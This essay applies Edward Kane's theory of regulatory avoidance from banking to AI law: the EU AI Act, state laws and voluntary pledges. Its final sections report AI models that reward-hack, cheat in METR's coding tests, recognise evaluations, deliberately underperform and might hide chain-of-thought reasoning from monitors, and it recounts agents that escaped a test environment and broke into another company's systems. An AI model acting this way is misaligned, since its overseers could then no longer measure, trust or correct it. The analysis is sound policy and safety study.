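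- Avoidance should stop where there is no close substitute. In *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (2022), Buchak and his co-authors found that non-banks replaced banks in mortgages that are easy to sell, but much less in loans that the lender has to keep and fund itself.
- Narrow rules should attract more avoidance than broad ones. The think tank ITIF (2011) draws this distinction, saying that firms invent ways round a rule when its scope is narrow. It would be wrong if firms avoided broad rules just as often.

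Kane's most distinctive claim, that firms adapt faster than regulators, has been tested the least. A fair test would start from a list of rules chosen before anyone knew what became of them, because historians mostly write about rules that firms avoided spectacularly. It would also define avoidance and response in advance. For example, firms could count as having avoided a rule once a fifth of the affected business has moved out of its reach, and the regulator could count as having responded once half of that business is back under control.

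By that standard, some of the favourite examples count against Kane's theory. Companies took more than ten years to make much use of the nonbank-bank gap, and Congress then took well under ten to close it. Kane could reply that the companies' delay should be measured from when the gap became profitable. That is reasonable, but outsiders can seldom tell when that happened, so his defenders could again adjust the theory to fit the facts.

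### Rules that lasted

Rules that survive for decades are a harder test of the cycle. The Banking Act of 1933 separated commercial banking from investment banking, the business of selling companies' new shares and bonds to investors. Congress did not repeal the separation until 1999. It might have lasted because avoiding it was costly, because firms benefited from it, or because regulators enforced it well.

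The law barred banks from having an affiliate "engaged principally" in the securities business, which left a gap for affiliates that mainly did something else. The Federal Reserve first let banks use this gap for corporate securities in the late 1980s. It capped the restricted business at 5 percent of the affiliate's revenue in 1987, then raised the cap to 10 percent in 1989 and 25 percent in 1996. Under the original cap, an affiliate needed $95 million of permitted revenue, for instance from trading government bonds, for every $5 million of restricted revenue, so only very large banks could avoid the rule this way.

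For decades banks also had little to gain from avoiding the rule, since large companies still came to them for loans. By the 1980s, manufacturers were turning to commercial paper instead, and banks wanted to earn fees from selling it. The timing fits Kane's condition for when avoidance is profitable.

Securities firms benefited from a law that kept banks out of their business, and they did much of the enforcing themselves. A mutual-fund trade group won a Supreme Court case in 1971 that stopped banks from running a kind of mutual fund. In 1984 securities dealers persuaded the Court that commercial paper counted as a security under the same law. When the firms that benefit from a rule can afford to sue, its enforcement depends much less on how fast a regulator moves. Kane's account of slow agencies leaves out these private enforcers.

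All three explanations therefore have some support, and one case cannot distinguish between them. But enforcement and private benefit were still strong in the 1980s, when the separation began to weaken. By then, banks stood to gain more, and the Federal Reserve was more willing to let them.

Other rules lasted for different reasons. The savings ceilings lasted 53 years, but they hardly mattered for much of the first 30 because market rates were low. The ban on checking interest lasted 78 years even though banks paid interest in other forms throughout, so a rule can remain law long after it has lost much of its effect.

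The separation of banking from commerce is a better example of a rule that has kept working. It remains law seventy years after the Bank Holding Company Act, and the main surviving exception, for industrial loan companies, has stayed small. Congress had to amend the act twice to keep the separation effective, so its history follows Kane's cycle, but most of the rule survived each round.

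## AI developers as regulated firms

Kane's argument depends on a rule that burdens a firm, a lawful way to avoid it, and a regulator that adapts more slowly than the firm. These conditions can exist outside banking. But in Europe and the United States, the companies that develop the most capable AI models have been subject to binding rules written for them only since August 2025. It is too early to study several rounds of avoidance and regulatory response, so the best available test of the argument is to examine each premise separately.

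### The laws and what triggers them

A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust it until it performs well. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is called training compute. Several laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task. A company that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do serious damage across society. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

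| Law | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Offering the model in the EU | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training material | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Assessing and reducing risks, security, reporting serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office |
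| California, from January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publishing a safety framework and following it, reporting critical incidents | State attorney general |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | State attorney general and a new state office |

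New York put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. Illinois has also passed a law on developers of the most capable models.

A cluster of 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the EU's threshold in about 29 days and California's in about 290. Only a few companies can afford a training run that reaches California's threshold.

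The EU AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or marks exams. National authorities enforce most of these duties. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models and the systems that developers build on their own models.

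The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. A developer of that size would hardly notice California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, so, apart from the damage to its reputation, it might find openly breaking the law cheaper than any scheme to get around it.

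### Whether the rules cost enough to avoid

Developers have a reason to avoid a rule only if obeying it is expensive. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by as much as 17 percent. A start-up that spends €1 million building a hiring tool might pay €170,000 more, enough to make it look for an exemption.

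For the largest developers, paperwork on this scale is a trivial expense compared with training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But if a new model would bring in $50 million a week, a rule that requires an extra month of safety testing postpones more than $200 million of revenue and may let a rival release first. Kane's condition therefore suggests that large developers will mostly accept documentation rules but look for ways around rules that can delay a release.

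### Predicted avoidance

*Red Teaming AI Policy* is the most systematic attempt to work out how companies might avoid the EU AI Act. The three researchers call this conduct "avoision" because it lies on the line between avoidance and evasion. They include a method only if it keeps to the letter of the Act, defeats its intent and would save a company money, so nearly all the methods they include are avoidance in Kane's sense.

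They sort the methods by how much of the Act a company escapes:

- A company can try to place its product outside the Act altogether.
- It can claim one of the exemptions, such as those for scientific research and open-source models.
- It can accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties.

The EU AI Act applies to a foreign company when its system's output is used in the EU. A company could try to avoid the Act by having a person outside the EU review the output first. Suppose a recruitment company runs its software outside the EU to score applicants for a job in Paris. A clerk there approves the scores and sends the employer a shortlist. The company could argue that the output stayed abroad and that only the clerk's decision reached France.

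If the clerk accepts 98 scores out of 100, the applicants face nearly the same risk as before. People tend to rely too much on AI advice, as Yew and colleagues point out, so a human reviewer may add little protection. But the argument could well fail in court, because the Act's preamble says the Act should reach output intended for use in the EU, to prevent circumvention.

In the other example, the company changes the category its product falls into. An AI system intended for marking students' work counts as high-risk. The company could instead offer the same technology as a general-purpose model that teachers, among many others, can use. It would then have the lighter duties of a model provider. Schools might use the model in the same way, and its mistakes might affect students just as badly. A school that adopted the model specifically for marking could even take on the high-risk provider's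 duties itself, because the Act can transfer them to whoever changes a system's intended purpose.

The research exemption has a precedent in the international whaling rules, which allowed hunting for science. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under that exemption. For open-source models, the researchers worry that companies will publish a model but withhold the documentation, or release one that few others can afford to run. Such a company would gain an exemption meant for people who share useful technology. The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it offers little to the largest developers.

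### Documented avoidance

These are predictions. Yew and colleagues say there was little documentation of such conduct under the EU Act when they wrote, and they rely mostly on what companies had done under other laws. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, predicts that companies will split up or rebrand high-risk systems to stay below regulatory thresholds, but gives no example of a company doing so.

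The closest documented examples come from other areas. Google argued in an American court that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the processing took place on remote servers, and the court refused to dismiss the case. The software company Workday proposed that AI laws should cover a system only if it is a "controlling" factor in a decision, which might exclude some of its own products. Workday was trying to influence a rule before it was written, which fits Kane's account, but it had not avoided an existing rule.

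In August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material. The omission looks more like non-compliance than avoidance, and some of the companies may not have broken the rules, because models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the duties for general-purpose models.

Documented avoidance is scarce because firms do not yet need expensive schemes to escape the main duties for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027. Both worked examples above involve such systems. Kane's premise about avoidance is therefore plausible for AI but largely untested, and a search in 2028 would be much more informative than one now.

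### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while the abilities become clear only later. The proxy works as long as more capable models need more compute.

In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, said that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, OpenAI had found that it could improve its models more cheaply by putting more effort into the later stages of training and applying them to a smaller underlying model.

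Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trained an older model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a better one with 8 × 10²⁵. Both are above the EU's threshold, but only the older, weaker model is above California's. California's threshold would then miss the model that deserved more scrutiny, although the developer might still have some duties because of the older one.

GPT-5 was not a case of avoidance. OpenAI released it in August 2025, before California's governor signed the state's law. The EU's threshold was ten times lower than California's, and GPT-4 had probably crossed it in 2023. OpenAI also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties, including those on systemic risk. Saving compute was worth a great deal of money regardless of the law. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, which would be odd if OpenAI had been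 trying to stay under a threshold.

Ordinary technical change can weaken a threshold as much as avoidance can. The cause matters mainly because it determines the remedy. If companies are exploiting a detail in how the law counts operations, officials can correct that detail, but if compute has become a poor guide to what models can do, they need a better measure.

A few kinds of evidence could help to tell the two apart:

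- Avoidance should leave an unusual number of models just below the threshold. If developers train many models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and few with 1.1 × 10²⁵, the law is probably influencing them.
- Technical change should appear everywhere. A developer that does not sell in Europe or California has no legal reason to save compute, so if it adopts the same methods, the methods are probably worthwhile in themselves.
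- A developer that avoids the threshold should accept some loss to do so, such as a slightly worse model or a more awkward way of training.

The first test will be hard to run because few companies train models near these thresholds. The German study of bank lending used detailed loan records from 45 banks. A handful of developers that each release two or three large models a year may never provide enough cases.

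Some methods could serve either purpose. In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to help train a small "student", which can then perform nearly as well. The student's own training may fall below 10²⁵ operations even if the teacher's was far above. The EU Act's preamble counts compute used to generate artificial training data, so some of the teacher's compute should be included, but it does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. A company might use distillation because small models are cheaper to run, and gain the legal advantage as a side effect. It may be impossible to tell how much each reason mattered, as with money-market funds, which grew because of both the interest ceilings and cheaper computers.

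Regulators also depend on developers to report their own compute use. An open letter to EU leaders, signed by several campaign groups and by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Training spread over many separate computers would make total compute harder to establish, so a developer could say, perhaps honestly, that it did not know it had crossed the compute threshold.

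Kane's 1981 argument applies to this problem even when no one is trying to avoid a rule, because he expected fast technical change to weaken rules written for older technology. But his usual account, in which a firm searches for a loophole, would mislead a regulator who applied it to GPT-5.

### Promises before and instead of rules

Kane expected an industry to offer voluntary restraint when it feared a law, and to relax that restraint when the threat passed. AI developers have made many such promises. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one of the best known in 2023, when it committed to pausing development of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate.

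In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks. The newsletter Transformer titled its account *The end of voluntary pauses*, and critics took the change as proof that developers will not keep voluntary commitments to pause when they face competition.

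The dates partly fit Kane's account. Anthropic made the pledge when governments were considering new rules, and dropped it under an American administration that opposed them. But some legal pressure remained. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025, and California's law had taken effect a month before Anthropic dropped the pledge.

California's law also creates an incentive that Kane did not discuss. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can penalise them for not following it. This gives developers a reason to promise less, or to keep their boldest promises out of the framework. There is no sign that this was Anthropic's motive, but regulators should expect the effect in general.

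Anthropic's explanation is coherent and consistent with good faith. A company that pauses alone gives up a great deal and may do little for safety. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge, so either it misjudged how hard the pledge would become to keep, or the pledge was always weaker than it sounded. In both cases, the public could rely on it only while it was easy to keep.

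The second case is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Forbes article *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

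The accord followed a summer of alarming incidents. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the time of the accord, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry and federal officials were investigating the main developers. An industry under this scrutiny has good reason to show concern, so the timing fits Kane's account at least as well as the bankers' 1974 statement did.

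A joint promise answers Anthropic's objection to acting alone, since every signatory accepts the same burden. That is a good reason to sign, but the promise works only if each company believes the others will keep their word, and without penalties they have little assurance of that.

OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules fits self-suasion badly. It made the call on September 9, less than three weeks before the signing, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, whereas the bankers of 1975 lobbied against turning their guidelines into law. If Congress now takes up a bill, the six companies' response will show whether they support making the accord's promises enforceable or cite the accord as a reason to do nothing.

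### The states, Washington and Brussels

A bank can choose its regulator by choosing a charter, but an AI developer has less choice because the EU AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based. To avoid the Act, a developer has to give up European customers or at least withhold some products from them. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if the rules proved too hard to follow, but it stayed and signed the code of practice. A threat to leave can still lead legislators to soften a rule while they are writing it, even if the company would never carry it out.

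American developers get stronger leverage over EU regulators from their own government. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, on competition in digital markets. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". If the AI Office wants to fine an American developer, it has to consider that the US might respond with tariffs on European cars. The bankers Kane described could lobby their own regulators, but they seldom had a foreign government lobbying on their behalf.

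The US federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it never became law. Supporters of the ban argued that state rules would make America lose the AI race to China. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) argues against the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that a lead in AI does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that drops its rules would therefore gain a few months at most and keep the risks. He also says that good regulation often helps innovation.

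His first point is the stronger one. It would fail only if a lead of a few months were enough to decide the race, as some people in the industry believe. The second relies heavily on research into environmental rules and may not hold for a rule that delays a model's release. Right or wrong, the race argument weakens regulators, because each government can cite the other's lack of rules as a reason to hold back from regulating.

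Competition among American states has so far not produced the lax rules that Kane's critics feared. New York largely copied California's approach instead of weakening it. A state with weaker rules would gain little, since a developer with customers in California must obey California's law anyway. Politics may also be moving toward stricter rules. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, and the EU renewed its push for a global agreement.

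### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators had to add one during negotiations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force |
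| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| Late August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties apply to high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices |

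The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first by 16 months and the second by 12. The law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have started.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the official reasons for the postponement were that technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. Those are failures of capacity, but incentives probably played a part too. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had also slowed the Act down. Companies did not have to find a loophole, and the postponement was worth more to them than most loopholes would have been because it was free and covered everyone.

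In the same law, the EU also extended the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on the first day. So legislators can add a rule quickly when the harm is obvious and hardly anyone defends it.

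For the most capable models, the important gap is the year between August 2025, when the duties began, and August 2026, when the Commission could enforce them. METR, an American research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, as several estimates in 2026 suggested, it grows eightfold in a year.

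The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which means growth by a factor of about 3.3 in a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which means a factor of about 17.

GPT-5, which came out in the week that the duties began, scored 214 minutes in METR's January table. Eight times that is more than 28 hours, but METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so nobody could confirm growth on that scale. In March 2026 METR also corrected an assumption in its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Its tasks come mostly from software work, and the score is the length of task that a model completes only half the time. The ability to complete longer tasks also does not translate directly into greater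 danger.

Even at the slowest of these rates, the models of August 2026 were well ahead of those the duties first applied to. The regulated product changed while the regulator was waiting for permission to act, whereas the lags Kane described begin when firms avoid a rule.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that year's incidents and what the companies had changed in response. Several campaign groups wanted it to go on to evaluations and fines.

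### Staff, money and access

About 145 people work at the AI Office, but only around 35 to 40 of them supervise the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reported that one outside researcher thought the job needed more than 150. The article attributed slow hiring largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, from the Croatian site tportal. The Commission has announced reinforcements, which AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) put at 38.

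OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees in 2025. Their stock awards averaged roughly $1.5 million each, The Wall Street Journal reported that December, and no public agency can come close to matching that pay.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money for technical work than most such bodies. In 2025 it advertised a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, with pay of up to about £145,000. It cannot demand a model or block one, so it tests models that developers agree to share. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, also relies on agreements with developers. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, less than the combined stock awards of ten average OpenAI employees.

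| Body | People on the most capable models | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 35 to 40 | Can demand it by law |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | By agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Small staff | By agreement |

Developers can still give extensive access by agreement. In September 2026 the British institute reported that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with some of the model's safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web. An enforcement agency might have needed a legal fight to get the same cooperation. But a developer can withdraw its cooperation when the results become embarrassing, and the institute could not compel it to continue.

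The AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but few people to use them, and part of what it enforces depends on the developers' judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. The Act does not require them to disclose these as choices. A developer could choose a lenient test for honest technical reasons or because it expects to pass, and an official who sees only the result cannot tell which. Some models may also behave differently during testing, which makes the results even harder to interpret.

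The Act generally exempts tests that take place before a model's release, and the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. Uuk relays the New York Times' view that this left enforcement unclear. In Kane's terms, this is a gap in the statute, and hiring more staff would not close it. There is no sign that OpenAI ran its tests before release in order to escape the Act.

It is too early to say whether the AI Office lacks the will to act as well as the means. It used its milder powers promptly. An official told Soares that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, which could be a sensible first step or an excuse for not going further. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had complained by October that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

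### Where developers differ from banks

Kane could assume that when one bank found a loophole, many others would copy it. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. If each has a 2 percent chance of finding a given loophole in a year, the chance that at least one of six finds it is about 11 percent, compared with 87 percent for a hundred banks. A small number of firms is also easier to watch. But each can afford excellent lawyers, and if one escapes a rule, a large part of the industry has escaped it. Regulators also have fewer cases to learn from.

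An AI developer has no deposit insurance, so its customers and investors have more reason than insured depositors to care about its mistakes. But an AI system may harm people who are neither customers nor investors, such as those at Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A company's owners also cannot lose more than the company is worth. If a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 billion. The rest falls on other people, much as a failed bank's losses fall on the deposit insurer, except that no one collects a premium for bearing it.

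Some developers ask for regulation, perhaps to limit competition. Kane noted that successful firms often want rules that keep newcomers out, and a large company can bear the fixed cost of compliance more easily than a small one. A more favourable explanation is that a company that would like to be more careful may fear losing ground to rivals, and a law that binds them all removes that fear. OpenAI's record doesn't clearly support either explanation. In March 2025 it warned the American government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Abiri treats such warnings as arguments against regulation. Eighteen months later it asked for mandatory rules. The details of the bills a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its general statements. A company that mainly wants protection from competitors should favour expensive licences and paperwork, while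 one that wants to end a race should accept limits that bind the leaders most.

Banking regulators have usually learned from failures, as Congress did when it rewrote the law after the thrift collapse. Kane's cycle can go on indefinitely because someone is always left to write the next rule, and money can repair much of the damage. Some harms the EU Act lists under systemic risk, such as a biological attack or the loss of control over an AI system, might leave no chance to correct the rules afterward. A regulator who takes that possibility seriously has to act before a failure occurs, with much weaker evidence than Congress had in 1989, and will sometimes burden developers to prevent harms that would never have happened.

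## AI systems that adapt to tests

In practice, a developer regulates its own AI models by setting tests for them, penalising unwanted behaviour during training and deciding when to release them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes controls at each stage: isolated environments during research, tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards after public release. If a model can satisfy such controls without serving their purpose, Kane's cycle could also occur within a company.

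### How training can produce avoidance

Developers do much of this training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader is usually software, often another AI model. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compares this with people who interpret regulations in unforeseen ways, or who lie about their birthday to get free cake.

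| Part of the cycle | Savings ceilings | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A limit on deposit interest | A test, or a penalty during training |
| Avoidance | Sources of funds that did not count as deposits | Behaviour that satisfies the test without serving its purpose |
| Re-regulation | A wider definition of a deposit | A new test, a corrected grader or retraining |

Bankers looked for loopholes because the ceilings cost them money, but training can lead a model to exploit a loophole without any intent on the part of the developer or the model. Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs. Honest attempts pass the grader's checks 40 percent of the time, while a shortcut that produces useless programs passes 90 percent of the time. At first, the model uses the shortcut by chance in 1 percent of attempts. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to its success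 rate, the shortcut accounts for 37 percent of attempts after five rounds and 97 percent after ten.

The developer can respond with a better check, but it has to catch more than about 56 percent of the shortcuts before honest work becomes more common again. If it catches only half, shortcuts still succeed 45 percent of the time and keep spreading. Catching 80 percent cuts their success rate to 18 percent. This threshold resembles Kane's condition for banks, with the score in place of profit.

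Kane's distinction between avoidance and evasion is harder to apply here. The developer gives the model written instructions, but the grader's score determines what the model learns. A shortcut may break the instructions and still satisfy the grader, so it would be evasion if judged by the instructions and avoidance if judged by the score.

### The developer's two roles

An AI developer acts as a regulator of its own models while being regulated by government. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to California's law and the stricter duties of the EU AI Act. In some cases it also covers models used only within the company, because they might circumvent oversight.

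Governments learn about these models largely from developers' own tests. If a model has adapted to a test, the developer can report the result honestly and still mislead the government. Developers also benefit from good results, much as the thrift regulators benefited from generous accounting.

Firms do not always act on that incentive. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it followed people's wishes. The model was less honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further.

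### Cheating in METR's tests

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model obtained hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

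The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if METR discards those attempts and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The task length would therefore be longer than, equal to or shorter than the model's 50 percent horizon, depending on how METR treats cheating.

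METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure was far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

Even the lowest figure would be too high if METR missed some cheating, though it would be too low if the model could have solved some of the same tasks honestly. The assessment also does not prove that the model intended to deceive anybody. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the difference between models may come from the test itself.

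OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

### Recognising a test

A model can also behave differently in cases that look like tests. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 percent of those cases and 10 percent of others. If 90 percent of the developer's test cases look like tests, the developer measures a rate of 1.9 percent. If only 5 percent of cases in ordinary use look like tests, the rate in ordinary use is about 9.6 percent. In Kane's terms this is a procedural gap, because the conduct falls outside what the supervisor examines.

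In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied how often models recognise such tests. They used versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps, or a chain of thought, before it answers. These versions came from a part of o3's training that aimed only to make it more capable, before any safety training. The researchers gave them invented situations in which a model could misbehave, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible programming task, and counted how often the chain of thought mentioned that this might be a test of the model's conduct.

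OpenAI reported in a March 2026 follow-up that the share rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during this part of training, even though the training included no tests of conduct. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability. A broader category, reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model, rose on both kinds of test. OpenAI suggests that such reasoning may be generally useful for getting high scores.

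These figures measure what the model wrote, which may be more or less than what influenced its answer. They also do not prove that training made the model behave worse. In one test that OpenAI examined closely, misconduct rose and fell but ended near where it began. However, the 2025 study found that recognising a test affected how often the finished o3 misbehaved.

Later training changed o3 in different ways on different tests:

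| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | Fell from 54.9% to 2.7% | Fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | Rose from 23.5% to 54.5% | Rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |

The first row may show a success for safety training, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 3 of every 10,000 sampled ChatGPT replies.

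### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Developers use a second model to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misconduct. Lowering the first model's score whenever the monitor flags something can teach it to conceal those signs.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, therefore advises developers not to train on the chain of thought. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that models do not learn to evade the monitor. If a grader sees only the finished work, training does not directly reward reasoning that looks good, and the reasoning remains useful evidence. The German loan officers described earlier worked under the opposite arrangement, which may be why some stopped recording their doubts.

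Developers have not always kept to this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI found little sign of damage in its analysis, and the reviewer mostly agreed.

Some evidence also suggests that models in early 2026 could not easily disguise their reasoning at will. Researchers asked models to follow simple instructions about their reasoning, such as not using a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 percent of the time in long passages, and that most other models stayed below 10 percent. This makes deliberate concealment by those models less likely. But training can change what a model writes even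 if the model cannot make the same change on request, so the result does not justify letting graders see the reasoning.

Test results can also mislead when developers fix only the faults that tests reveal. If a model has 100 faults and the tests reveal 80, a developer that fixes those 80 and reruns the same tests will find none, although 20 remain. OpenAI notes that developers turn cases they catch in use into new tests and then improve the model's results on them, which may favour whatever the tests miss. METR says, for a similar reason, that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults. It found the visible faults of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported them.

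### Where the analogy fails

A developer may lobby legislators, sue its regulator or choose its jurisdiction, but its model does none of these things. Much of Kane's account concerns the coalitions that create and preserve a rule, which have no counterpart in training. A developer that decides a test is useless can drop it without a vote.

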